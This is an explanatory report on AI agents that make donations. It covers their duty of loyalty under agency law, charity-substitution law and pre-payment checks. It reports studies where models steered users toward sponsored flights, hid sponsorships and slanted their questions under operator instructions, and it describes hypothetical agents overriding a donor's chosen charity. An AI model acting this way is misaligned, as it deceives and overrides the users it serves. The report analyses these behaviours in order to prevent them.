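The idea comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law that courts often follow, uses the term "principal" for the person on whose behalf someone acts. The duties it describes are easiest to see if a human assistant makes the food bank gift from the earlier example. The user says, "Give $100 to the food bank." The assistant uses a platform page that charges $115, and $97 reaches the food bank through a fund.

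Under the duty of loyalty (section 8.01), the assistant must act for the user's benefit in everything connected with the task. If the food bank takes gifts on its own website without a tip, the assistant must have a reason related to the user for using the platform instead. It could use the platform because the user wants all the year's tax receipts in one place, but not because of a friendship with the platform's owner.

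**No hidden benefit (section 8.02).** The assistant must not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the gift. A $3 referral fee from the platform would break this rule even if the fee did not reduce what the food bank received.

**Staying within authority (section 8.09).** The assistant must follow the user's lawful instructions and do only what the user has authorised. Its authority includes what it reasonably understands the task to require, but a $15 tip to the platform is hard to justify as part of "give $100". Riedl and Desai explain that a person who spends $150 with authority for $100 may have to pay the other $50. By the same reasoning, the assistant could owe the user $15.

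**Giving information (section 8.11).** The assistant must make a reasonable effort to tell the user facts that the user would want to know or that matter to the task, such as the fund's power to choose another charity. The duty also covers facts that the assistant should have known, so an assistant that never opened the linked policy may still have breached the duty.

Under section 8.06, the user's consent excuses a breach of loyalty only if the assistant acts in good faith, deals fairly and discloses the facts that would reasonably affect the user's judgment. Approving a screen that reads "Donation to the food bank, $115" wouldn't excuse the referral fee. The user can consent in advance to a specified type of transaction, so a clear agreement to allow referral fees might be enough, though a vague sentence in the terms of service probably wouldn't be.

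This last rule is the main difference between the loyalty view and reliance on approvals, because it depends on what the user knew when they said yes.

### Who would owe the duty

An AI system is not an agent in this legal sense, because agency is a relationship between persons who both agree to it. The law disciplines human agents with damages and sometimes criminal penalties, but Riedl and Desai point out that neither works on software. Users have no substitute at present, because conversational AI owes them no fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put their interests first, according to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026).

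A company would therefore have to owe the duty. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that the developer should owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. The developer could not then make design choices that put users' welfare second to keeping them engaged or making money from them.

Several companies may share control of an agent. One company's model can run inside another's wallet app and search for charities with a third company's software. The company that runs the app seems to owe the user most of the duty, because it makes the commission deals and writes the model's standing instructions. The model's developer has some responsibility too, since training affects how readily the model will follow instructions that hurt the user.

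Wagman treats loyalty as one of three layers missing from agent payments. The first is the richer mandate she proposes instead of constant approval. It would also record the trade-offs the user accepts. The seller's agent, the payment provider and any later arbiter should be able to check the relevant parts of the mandate without seeing the user's private instructions.

Her second layer is a liability framework that sets in advance who pays when an agent stays within its spending limit but departs from the user's purpose. The loss might fall on whichever party could have prevented it at the lowest cost. She compares this to the card industry's switch to chips, when companies that hadn't adopted the technology had to cover certain counterfeit losses, which gave them a strong reason to upgrade.

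The third layer is the duty of loyalty itself, modelled on the rules for brokers and financial advisers. Wagman wants enforceable standards for whose interests an agent serves, how it discloses paid influence, and how outsiders can verify that it followed the mandate. OpenAI took no cut of purchases when it launched ChatGPT Wallet, but she warns that business models change. Once a platform earns money from sellers, its agent has a conflict of interest that the user can't see.

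Researchers are also trying to build loyalty into agents. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, and Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab are jointly working on agents that put consumers' interests first, in a project called Loyal Agents. Elsewhere at Stanford, Genasci Smith, Wu and King explain in *Designing Loyalty* that agents differ from chatbots because the user delegates a goal and the agent chooses the actions. A conflict of interest can therefore affect any step, including the search, the comparison, the agent's questions and the final recommendation.

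### What developers tell their models about divided loyalty

AI companies already have rules for when a business and a user want different things. A business that builds a product on a model, often called an operator, gives the model standing instructions in a system prompt, which users usually don't see. According to Riedl and Desai, the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its guide to how its models should behave, ranked the platform's instructions first, the product developer's second, and the user's third.

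The document included an example in which a customer asks a company's assistant about a competitor's product. The assistant declines and offers to talk about the company's similar products, and OpenAI approved of this answer. The answer is normal for a shop's own assistant, but Riedl and Desai object to the same behaviour in an agent that a platform offers to users as their personal shopper, because the agent would then be working partly for the platform.

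Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets operators restrict what Claude does for users but not turn it against their basic interests. Claude should also be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. Under these rules, a donation platform could limit Claude to the platform's own pages but could not have it falsely tell a donor that the food bank refuses direct gifts. However, the constitution does not impose the full duty of a human agent, who would have to mention the cheaper option of giving directly without being asked.

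Both companies have also made promises about advertising. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, reviewed the policies of the main AI assistants as of May. OpenAI said that ads in ChatGPT are clearly labeled, appear below the answers, and do not influence them. Anthropic said that Claude would have no ads and that advertisers would not influence its responses. These promises are about the companies' own assistants, but another business can build a shopping or giving agent on one of their models and have its own sponsors.

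### What models do when the operator has sponsors

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as booking assistants for a travel site. They told each model in the system prompt that the site earned commission from certain airlines, and encouraged but did not require it to favour them. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or an unsponsored one at about half the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, and picked the sponsoring airlines at random.

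Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Users whose messages suggested they were well off got the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time, compared with 49% for poorer users. An agent that can guess a donor's income might similarly recommend a large platform tip more often to donors who seem well off.

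In another experiment, the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 still brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about the flights from any model, but on average, 65% of the replies that mentioned a sponsored alternative didn't disclose the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose it in 98% of such replies, although it was among the models least likely to recommend the sponsored flight in the first experiment. A model can give fairly sound recommendations and still omit a sponsorship that a human agent would have to disclose.

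The travel blog View from the Wing objects, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, that the models simply followed instructions and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best one. The experiment doesn't show that any real product steers its users, but it does show that an operator could easily make one do so, since a suggestion in the system prompt was enough for most models. Following instructions can't be the whole explanation, because models with the same instructions behaved very differently. When told to promote payday lenders to users in financial trouble, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did, while each of the other nine models tested did so at least 60% of the time.

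Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) report in *Just Ask for a Table* that users can counteract much of this themselves. In May 2026, they repeated the flight test on two OpenAI models and ten open models, whose weights anyone can download. They then added one of four short requests to the user's message.

| What the user added | Sponsored picks, ten open models | Sponsored picks, two OpenAI models |
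|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The title overstates the table's effect. The request for a table also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule alone reduced the rate at which the open models chose the sponsored flight to 2.4%. The two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were old by then, so their results are weak evidence about the company's current models. The open models are better evidence because they included two Qwen models from February and April 2026, which chose the sponsored flight 81% and 73% of the time without an added request and never with the table.

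Asking the model to be independent worked much less well than giving it a specific rule, and on two of the open models it made no improvement. A donor should therefore expect little from telling an agent to "act in my best interests". A better request would be "List every way to give to the food bank, with the legal recipient, the fees and the delivery date, and choose the one that gets it the most money." Nobody appears to have tested this on donations, and it can help only if the agent can find those facts.

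The measured rates also depend on which model grades the replies. When Maier and colleagues had three models grade the same answers from the open models, the rate of sponsored picks ranged from 47% to 71%, though the added requests worked whichever model did the grading. The researchers didn't try those requests on payday loans, which the open models promoted in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. They doubt that users in financial distress would be able to compare offers.

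### Influence from outside the system prompt

An agent whose maker has no sponsors can still favour whoever controls the page. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and tags across 500 scenarios for each type of product, and had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose among them.

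The models were less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" tag and more likely to choose one tagged "Overall Pick". They also favoured the top row. The researchers estimate that Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product there as an identical one directly below it. Telling the agent to ignore position made no significant difference. A donation platform could similarly promote certain charities with a badge or a place at the top of the page.

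Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may be less susceptible when they use more reasoning. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that position affected choices mainly when the models used less reasoning. A company that runs its agent on a cheap, fast setting might therefore expose users to more influence even without a deal with a seller.

Agents can discount a sponsored result only if they can recognise it. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for advertising in tools that agents use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. In November 2026, only 0.57% of the 101,363 open connection points they examined showed evidence of ads. But of the 6,499 ads they collected, just 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. An agent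 using such a tool to search for food banks could recommend a paid listing without any sign that somebody had paid for it.

Li (2026) showed with newer models, in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, that the question an agent asks can also steer the result. GPT-6 Sol asked a simulated shopper one question about what they wanted, and a separate recommender, which didn't know about any sponsor, then chose between two products. With a neutral question, the recommender picked the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases (40%). That rate did not change when GPT-6 Sol was told that the platform would profit from the sponsored product, but it rose to 70% when the model was told to ask about that product's main strength and leave out its rival's.

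Li's test is small and uses invented shoppers and preferences, and the harmful instruction had to state the trick explicitly. Only the model that wrote the question received the mild instruction, so the result doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol would resist a sponsor when making recommendations. But the method would be easy to use on donors. An agent could ask, "Would you like an instant receipt?" and never ask, "Do you mind if a fund can choose another charity?" The donor's honest answer would then make the platform's page look like the natural choice.

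### Can anyone check that an agent is loyal?

One objection to a duty of loyalty is that nobody could enforce it, because a disloyal choice can look just like an honest one. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities. Applied to the food bank gift, it would be:

influence = P(agent picks the platform's page, with the deal) − P(agent picks the platform's page, without the deal)

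If the agent picks the platform 70% of the time with the deal and 40% without it, for the same user in the same circumstances, the deal's influence is 30 percentage points. The company could measure this by running its agent many times with and without the deal. A donor sees only one choice and can't tell which of the two probabilities produced it.

Even a full transcript may not show whether the agent was loyal to the user. Li had another model review 20 of the conversations that contained slanted questions, and it rated every final recommendation as consistent with the evidence in the conversation. When it considered whether the question had covered the real trade-off, the same model identified the problem in all 20. An auditor would therefore have to examine what the agent asked and searched for, as well as what it recommended.

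The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* replies that if companies can't ensure their agents act in good faith, that is a reason not to release them. That goes too far, since nobody can directly observe a human broker's motives either. This is why agency law also bans conduct that is easier to detect. An investigator can find a referral fee in a company's contracts and accounts without working out why the agent chose a particular page. A ban on hidden fees would leave other sources of bias, such as a preference for the top row, but it would remove the main reason for a company to steer its users.

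Pouryousef and colleagues propose that every paid result an agent receives should be labelled as an ad, with details of who paid, why the tool selected it and where the link leads. The user's app could display this label directly, regardless of what the model wrote. Tool operators might lie, but the app could check their claims against the affiliate codes in the links.

A perfectly loyal agent can still be wrong about the facts. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models agents that choose among platforms for a user while the platforms exaggerate what they offer. If the agents don't keep track of which platforms exaggerated before, every platform can claim to be a perfect match, and the agents do no better than choosing at random. Keeping track helps, but an agent learns about a platform only when the user has tried something that platform recommended,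 so the experience needed for a guaranteed benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms. Donors are worse placed than shoppers to provide this feedback, because they may never hear whether the food bank got the money.

### How a loyal agent would make money

A strict ban on payments from third parties could deprive users of free agents and sometimes of good suggestions. Running agents is expensive, and a company that can't earn money from sellers or platforms will have to charge its users. Qiu and Mei note that users with limited time may benefit when a system shows them relevant products, and in 16 of Li's 40 cases, the sponsored product was the best one for the shopper.

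The duty is less strict than this objection assumes. It allows subscriptions, and commissions if the user agrees after learning the relevant facts. An agent could tell the donor, "This platform pays us $3. The food bank's own page costs you less." Some donors would agree in order to keep the service free. This doesn't settle how many people would notice and understand such a message, but a company has a weak claim to income that depends on their not understanding it.

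Companies may also gain from being trustworthy, since people who doubt that an agent is on their side have good reason not to give it access to their money. A group of global banks published principles for agent payments in September 2026, and the headline of PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) describes the worry behind the principles.

### When loyalty becomes paternalism

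An agent that must serve the user's interests might decide for itself what those interests are. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* accepts that a fiduciary agent might not fulfil every request, and suggests that it should behave differently towards a user who shows signs of psychological distress. An agent making a donation might decide that a malaria charity would do more good than the food bank the user chose and send the money there, or lecture the user until they gave in.

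Riedl and Desai would consider this disloyal. In one of their examples, an agent buys a more expensive record player because the seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that matches the values the agent learned in training. The agent takes no commission, but it puts its own values ahead of the user's. They also describe loyalty as maximising the benefit to the user, which is risky for gifts unless the user decides what counts as a benefit. A donor may prefer a less efficient charity because it fed their family, or want to tip the platform because they like it.

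The duty to follow lawful instructions limits what a loyal agent can do. It can tell the user once that the food bank's own page is cheaper, or that a national charity buys food at lower prices, and then it should do what the user decides. If an obviously distressed user asks it to give away their savings, it can point out that the gift is irrevocable and ask them to confirm the amount. It is harder to say whether the agent should ever refuse, because agency law lets a human agent resign but not substitute a gift they prefer.

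Users can also limit what the agent tells them. Under the Restatement, a human agent doesn't have to disclose facts that the principal has said they don't want to know. A donor who is happy to give through a fund can tell the agent to stop mentioning the fund, and the agent should then bring it up again only if the fund changes its terms.

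## When another recipient may be accepted in place of the one named

A user who tells an agent to "give $100 to the food bank" may care less about that organisation than about feeding people nearby. If the food bank has closed, an agent that treats it as the only acceptable payee will pay nobody, while one that follows the broader purpose will look for another pantry in the same town. Both approaches exist in current systems. A signed mandate that allows only the food bank blocks every other payee, but a donation fund that can't pay the food bank may send the money to a similar charity.

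Courts have faced the same choice for centuries, usually over gifts from donors who had died and could no longer explain what they meant.

### How cy pres works

Cy pres, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible", lets a court move a charitable gift to a new purpose when the old one has failed. The New York Community Trust (2024) traces the doctrine to Reformation England, where certain Roman Catholic masses had become illegal and hundreds of trusts that paid for them needed something else to do with the money. A court traditionally has to find three things before it redirects a gift:

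1. The original purpose has failed because it is now illegal, impossible or impracticable.
2. The donor had a general charitable intent, meaning that they would rather have seen the gift continue in a changed form than end.
3. The new purpose is as near as possible to the old one.

The gift in *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867) met all three conditions. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, left $10,000 to turn public opinion against slavery, but the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery before the courts had settled what to do with the money. The highest court in Massachusetts found that Jackson had a general charitable intent, and the money went towards educating freed people in the former slave states.

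Beryl Buck left a trust for charitable work in Marin County, one of the richest counties in California. After the trust's oil shares rose sharply in value, the San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby. In *Estate of Buck* (1986), the judge refused because Marin still had charitable needs, and the chance to do more good elsewhere did not make Buck's purpose impracticable. An agent that wants to replace the user's food bank with a more effective malaria charity is in much the same position as the foundation.

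The outcome of *Evans v. Abney* (1970) depended on whether the donor had a general intent. Augustus Bacon, a senator from Georgia, left land to the city of Macon for a whites-only park. Once the city could no longer lawfully run a segregated park, Georgia's courts decided that segregation was essential to Bacon's plan. They refused to apply cy pres, and the land went to his heirs. The US Supreme Court upheld the result.

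*Beyond Donor Intent* explains that when nobody can prove a general intent, the money returns to the donor or, more often, to the donor's estate. Heirs therefore have a financial reason to argue that the donor cared only about the exact purpose, and trust documents rarely settle the point.

Section 413 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted in some form, removes much of this argument. The Utah Legislature's *Cy pres* and the Maine Legislature's *Cy pres* both follow it closely. A purpose can fail by becoming "wasteful" as well as unlawful, impracticable or impossible. The trust survives that failure, and the property does not go back to the donor or the donor's heirs. The court can redirect the property "in a manner consistent with the settlor's charitable purposes" (the settlor is whoever set up the trust), which is a looser standard than "as near as possible".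 In some circumstances, a clause in the trust that sends the property to a noncharitable recipient still overrides the court's power.

Lopez, in *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux*, calls section 413 the most important revision of cy pres since the nineteenth century because it turns one of the doctrine's traditional elements into a presumption. Bacon's heirs would probably have lost under section 413.

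An agent should not apply that presumption before it pays. The presumption suits a gift that the donor made long ago, where the alternative may be a windfall for distant relatives. If an agent finds that the food bank has closed and does not pay, the user still has the $100 and can decide what to do with it.

### Changing a restriction under the Uniform Act

Many restricted gifts are not trusts. The Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA) covers charitable funds that a charity holds itself, and every state except Pennsylvania has adopted some version of it, according to Nonprofit Issues' *May donor change restrictions on charitable gift?* Section 6 of UPMIFA lists the ways to change a restriction in order, starting with the donor.

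| Route | Who decides | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Donor consent | The donor and the charity, in a written or electronic record | Whenever both agree |
| Court change to management or investment | A court, after notice to the attorney general | The restriction is impracticable or wasteful, it impairs the fund, or circumstances the donor didn't foresee mean that a change would further the fund's purposes |
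| Court change to purpose | A court, after notice to the attorney general | The restriction is unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful |
| Small, old fund | The charity alone, 60 days after it notifies the attorney general | The same grounds as for a change of purpose, if the fund is below the state's threshold and more than 20 years old |

The Arizona Legislature's *Release or modification of restrictions on management, investment or purpose* lets a charity change the restrictions on a gift with the donor's consent, without approval from a court or the attorney general. When a court changes how a charity manages a fund, it tries to follow the donor's "probable intention". When a court changes the fund's purpose, the new use has to be consistent with the charitable purposes in the original gift document.

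The Michigan Legislature sets the small-fund threshold at $25,000. Illinois sets it at $50,000, according to FindLaw's *Release or modification of restrictions on management, investment, or purpose*. The Hawaii Legislature also lets a charity modify a fund under $250,000 without going to court if the attorney general consents. Suppose a college has a $30,000 fund from 1995 for buying typewriters. In Illinois, it could notify the attorney general, wait 60 days and spend the money on computers. In Michigan, the fund is too large for that route, so the college would need the donor's consent or a court's approval.

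A recent $100 gift is not old enough for the small-fund route in either state. If a user restricts such a gift to school-holiday meals and the food bank cancels the programme, the practical solution is to ask the user.

However, the official comment reproduced in Justia's *2022 Colorado Code* (2022) explains that a donor's release cannot change which charity benefits. If the charity agrees, a release can fix a gift to the wrong project at the right charity afterwards, but not a gift to the wrong charity. An agent therefore has more reason to interrupt the user over a doubtful recipient than over a doubtful purpose.

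### Small gifts to failed appeals in England and Wales

Charities in England and Wales have more freedom with small gifts. The Charity Commission's *Charity fundraising appeals* (updated February 2026) covers appeals that raise too little money or whose purpose becomes impossible, such as refurbishing a community café that then closes.

The charity first checks whether its appeal named a secondary purpose. If it did, the charity must use the money for that purpose and doesn't need to contact anyone. Otherwise, it must refund donors who said when they gave that they would want their money back, though it can deduct the reasonable cost of the refunds.

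The charity doesn't have to contact other donors about gifts of £120 or less, as long as it believes the donor gave no more than £120 to the appeal in its financial year. It also doesn't have to contact donors about money from cash collections, lotteries and competitions. Donors of larger gifts are entitled to a refund by default, and the Commission must approve the charity's plan for contacting them. The charity can also ask for permission to keep gifts that would be unreasonable to return.

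The trustees then choose a new purpose. They must consider whether it can be similar to the old one and whether it will be useful in present conditions. They can decide this themselves if the gifts they want to reuse total £1,000 or less. Above that, the Commission must authorise the decision. If 30 people gave £30 each to the café appeal, the trustees could reuse the £900 without asking anybody. If 60 people did, the trustees would need the Commission's approval to reuse the £1,800, but still wouldn't have to contact the donors.

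An agent that gives £10 a month to an appeal gives £120 in a year, which is just within the limit for the charity to treat the gifts as small. At £11 a month, the total is £132, and the user would normally be entitled to the offer of a refund if the appeal failed. The agent can protect smaller gifts by including a written request for a refund if the appeal fails, and the charity must then return even a £10 donation.

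The £120 rule is a poor model for the agent's own decisions. It spares a charity from tracing hundreds of donors, which could cost more than their gifts are worth, but an agent has one user and can usually reach them. The rule also covers only gifts made to an appeal. When a donor specifies a purpose that the charity never appealed for, the Commission advises the charity to contact the donor.

### The Red Cross Liberty Fund

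Donors can feel cheated even when their money reaches the charity they chose. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Bernadine Healy, the president of the American Red Cross, created the Liberty Fund as a special account for the victims. Ibarguen reported that the charity normally put donations into a general account for all emergencies. Healy then divided the new fund into parts, only one of which was for people affected by the attacks, according to Time.

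The fund had collected $543 million by mid-November. *American Red Cross reverses plan to set aside money* (McCaffrey, 2001) puts the amount reserved for possible future attacks at about $200 million. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *At Cross Purposes* gives more than $250 million for long-term programmes, including preparations for terrorism. ConsumerAffairs' *Red Cross Will Spend All 9-11 Donations on Victims* (2001) reports that about half the fund was intended for blood supplies and future attacks. The estimates probably differ because they include different programmes.

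Donors sent several thousand angry emails, and Congress held hearings. Representative Charles Bass said he didn't care "what it says on the back of an envelope", because Americans had thought the money was going to the victims. Healy had already resigned, partly because of disputes with her board over the fund. Her interim successor, Harold Decker, apologised and promised the victims would get the whole fund, as Fox News' *Red Cross Says All Liberty Fund Donations Will Go to Terror Victims* reported.

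By then the Red Cross had already spent part of the fund on other things. Of the $153.8 million it had distributed, $14.7 million had gone to public information about terrorism and $12 million to blood reserves, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *September 11 Donations* (2001). Payments then accelerated, and by the end of the year the charity had distributed $317.5 million and helped about 36,000 families, according to its figures in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Former Senator Chosen to Direct Red Cross Fund*. The Chronicle's *September 11 Donations* (2003) puts the final amount raised at $1.072 billion. Of this, the charity had spent $799 million on relief and earmarked another $215 million for the long-term mental health care of affected families.

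The Red Cross changed its plan because of public anger, before any court had to interpret the appeal, so the episode is weak evidence of what the charity could lawfully have done. But it shows that donors may rely far more on a fund's name and the news around it than on its written terms. An agent that checked only the payee would have missed the problem. It would also have had to compare the user's words ("help the victims") with the uses the charity had reserved the right to make of the money, which may not have been on the donation form.

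### Who can enforce a restriction

A restriction protects a donor only if somebody can enforce it, and in most states that person is the attorney general. Two cases show why it matters whether the donor can also go to court.

The Carl J. Herzog Foundation gave the University of Bridgeport $250,000 in 1987 and 1988 for medical education scholarships, and the university used the money for nursing students. The university closed its nursing school in June 1991 and told the foundation five months later. The foundation alleged that the university had mixed the scholarship money with its general funds and spent it. It wanted the fund restored, or passed to a local community foundation willing to run the scholarships.

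In *Carl J. Herzog Foundation, Inc. v. University of Bridgeport* (1997), a majority of the Connecticut Supreme Court held that the foundation lacked standing, the right to bring the case, so no court decided whether its allegations were true. A donor who has completed a gift can't enforce its terms unless the gift document reserves some control over the property, such as a right to take it back. The foundation argued that a law letting donors consent to changes must also let them object in court. The majority disagreed, partly because the drafters of the model law on which it was based had wanted to avoid giving donors so much control that they lost their tax deductions.

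The New York Appellate Division reached the opposite result in *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (2001). R. Brinkley Smithers, a recovered alcoholic, promised the hospital $10 million in 1971 for an alcoholism treatment centre. He fell out with the hospital and stopped paying after giving little more than half. He completed the gift in 1983, after the hospital's president had repeatedly promised to follow his terms and signed a letter accepting his restrictions.

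In 1995, a year after Smithers died, the hospital announced that it would sell the centre's building and move the patients into a hospital ward. His widow, Adele, demanded to see the accounts. The hospital admitted that it had been moving money from the centre's endowment into its general funds, and it returned nearly $5 million after the attorney general stepped in. The attorney general then agreed to let the hospital sell the building, which later sold for about $15 million, and put only $1 million of the proceeds back into the gift.

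Adele Smithers sued on behalf of her husband's estate. While her appeal was pending, the hospital agreed to give all the net proceeds to the gift's purposes. The court held that she could sue alongside the attorney general, because a donor is better placed than the attorney general to notice a breach and more likely to care about it. The dissenting judge objected that her husband had approved a sale in 1981, and that only the attorney general should be able to enforce a completed gift. The dissent may have been right about the building, but the attorney general learned of the missing endowment money only because she had investigated.

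Later New York State court decisions treat a donor's standing to enforce the terms of a gift as settled. That standing doesn't extend to how a charity is managed in general, and the courts have dismissed a donor's suit against a charity's officers and directors.

Some legislatures have since given certain donors a right to sue:

- Iowa did so in 2008 for people who have given an endowment fund more than $100,000 in total, according to Faegre Drinker's *Kansas Allows Donor Standing Under UPMIFA* (2023).
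- The Kansas Legislature's *Senate Substitute for House Bill No. 2170* (2023) covers restrictions in endowment agreements. Among the possible remedies, a court can transfer the fund to another charity.
- Georgia and Kentucky passed similar laws in 2024.
- Montana followed in April 2025 and applied its law to agreements going back to 1975. A donor has three years to sue after discovering a violation but can't get the money back.

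Faegre Drinker's *Montana Allows Donor Standing for Endowment Violations* explains that under the Montana law, a charity that can't meet a term must offer the donor an alternative that "closely matches" it, 90 days before going ahead. This is close to what a good agent would do, which is to describe the problem, propose something similar and wait for an answer.

Other states considered bills in 2026. Florida's bill, described in The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026), died on 13 March (Bill Sponsor, *Florida Senate Bill 1338*, 2026). Oklahoma's moved forward at the end of March (LegiPlex, *Oklahoma Senate Bill SB844*, 2025). A bill in the Ohio Legislature would let donors report a breach to the attorney general, who could then enforce the agreement.

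These laws protect endowments, so none of them would help someone who gave $100 to a food bank's general funds. Most users of giving agents will have no realistic way to enforce a purpose after the payment, whatever the charity promised.

### Reading an instruction as the user meant it

Donor-intent law mostly deals with gifts that have already been made. The law of agency covers the earlier stage, when an agent is deciding how to carry out an instruction. Under section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency*, a human agent may do what the principal's words state or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. The test is how the agent reasonably understands those words and objectives at the time.

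If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, it should use that meaning. If it doesn't, it should read the phrase as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context and its duty to the principal. For example, if the principal's messages always call St Mark's Pantry "the food bank", the agent should pay St Mark's, even if a larger charity nearby has "Food Bank" in its name. If the agent has no such history and finds two plausible food banks, it should ask which one the principal means.

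The casebook gives the example of a person told to drive a package across the country. They may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but not a games console. A card processing fee is like the petrol, because the agent may be unable to pay without it. A gift to another charity replaces the payment the user asked for, so it isn't incidental to paying the food bank.

Another of the Restatement's illustrations is closer to online giving. A photographer authorises a business manager to endorse and deposit cheques, and the manager understands that this doesn't include making other agreements. One cheque has a line on the back saying that endorsing it releases all claims against the publisher. Under the rule, the manager has no actual authority to give up those claims. An agent that clicks "donate" on a page whose terms let a fund choose another charity may be doing something similar, because permission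 to pay the food bank doesn't clearly include permission to let someone else choose the recipient.

Section 2.02 may also allow the agent to pay a substitute recipient. "Give $100 to a food bank near me" leaves the choice to the agent, and so does "Give $100 to the food bank, or to whoever is cooking Thanksgiving dinners if it's closed." The backup clause works like a secondary purpose in an English fundraising appeal, because the user has decided in advance what should happen if the first gift can't be made.

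Backup instructions are most useful for gifts too small to justify asking the user each time. The user could tell the agent in advance, "If the charity can't take a gift under $5, use another food bank in the county and list the change in my monthly summary." For a larger gift, the agent should ask and wait for an answer before moving the money. The user could miss a matching offer that ends at midnight, but they can still give later, and they usually can't recover a gift that went to the wrong place.

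### Five common substitutions

If the charity a user named has closed, an agent shouldn't assume that an apparent successor, such as a new food bank in the old one's building, is entitled to the gift, or that the user would want it to have the money. LCW's *New School Could Not Claim Donor's Gift After Original School Closed* describes a Connecticut case in which a donor named Rettich had left money to a school for its "general use and purposes". After the school closed, a corporation connected with a new school claimed the gift. The state's Supreme Court decided that Rettich's wording created an unrestricted gift to the original organisation, not one restricted to schooling, so the new school could not claim it.

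A renamed charity is the same legal recipient, so paying it is not a substitution. The agent can confirm this by checking that the old and new names share a tax number. The user should still see the new name on the receipt and know why it is there.

The recommendations below apply before the payment, when the user has left no backup instruction.

| Case | Nearest legal rule | What the agent should do | Where the analogy is weak |
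|---|---|---|---|
| The charity has closed | Cy pres can save a gift whose purpose has failed | Stop, then tell the user and offer alternatives | The user still has the money, so there is no gift to save |
| The charity has a new name | The legal recipient is the same | Proceed and report the new name; ask if the charity's work has also changed | The analogy is close if the tax numbers match |
| Another charity serves the same cause | Cy pres isn't available while the original purpose is still workable, as in *Buck* | Ask | A court may have to guess what a dead donor wanted; the agent can find out |
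| The gift would go to a general fund instead of a named project | The donor can release a restriction, and English charities can reuse small gifts to failed appeals | Ask | The English rule saves the cost of tracing many donors; the agent has only one user to contact |
| The gift would go to a pooled fund | The managers can choose recipients within the fund's purpose | Proceed if the user chose the fund; ask if the user named a charity | A user who chose the fund by name may not know its terms, as with the Liberty Fund |

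## Whether an agent can find out where the money will go

An agent can ask about a substitute recipient only if it notices the substitution before it pays. Most of the facts it needs are public, but they are in several places. Some describe only what a fund may do with a gift, so the agent can't tell from them what the fund will do.

### Six checks

Suppose the agent has found a donation page for the food bank. It can make five checks before it pays and one afterwards.

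| Check | Where to look | What the source can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the intended recipient by its registration number | The IRS's Tax Exempt Organization Search, or the Charity Commission's register in England and Wales | Whether a particular web page or bank account belongs to the charity |
| Find the payee of record | The donation form and its disclosures; for some bank transfers, a payee-name check | What the payee will do with the money |
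| Read the terms on redirection, delay and fees | The platform's terms and the policies of any fund behind it | Whether the fund will use its powers over this gift |
| Check the standing of the charity and the payee | The IRS's list of revoked exemptions and state charity registers | Whether either is about to run out of money |
| Compare the total with the instruction | The final payment screen | Fees that come out of the gift later, unless the terms list them |
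| Check the receipt | The receipt, then the platform or charity | Whether the money has reached the charity |

### Matching a name to a charity and its website

Several food banks may have similar names, so the agent should look for the charity's identification number. For American charities, this is the nine-digit employer identification number, which anyone can enter in the IRS search. The result gives the charity's legal name, shows whether gifts are deductible and often includes recent tax returns.

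Some genuine charities are missing from official registers. In the US, churches don't have to apply for tax-exempt status, so a church pantry may have no entry, and a project run under a fiscal sponsor has no entry of its own. In England and Wales, many charities with an income under £5,000 a year don't have to register.

A correct tax number on a donation page is weak evidence that the charity authorised the page, because anyone can copy the number from a public register. One of GoFundMe's unauthorised pages included the charity's real tax number. Starting from the register is safer. American charities usually give their website on their tax returns, so the agent can find the website there and use its donation link. The charity chose that link, though it may still lead to a fund.

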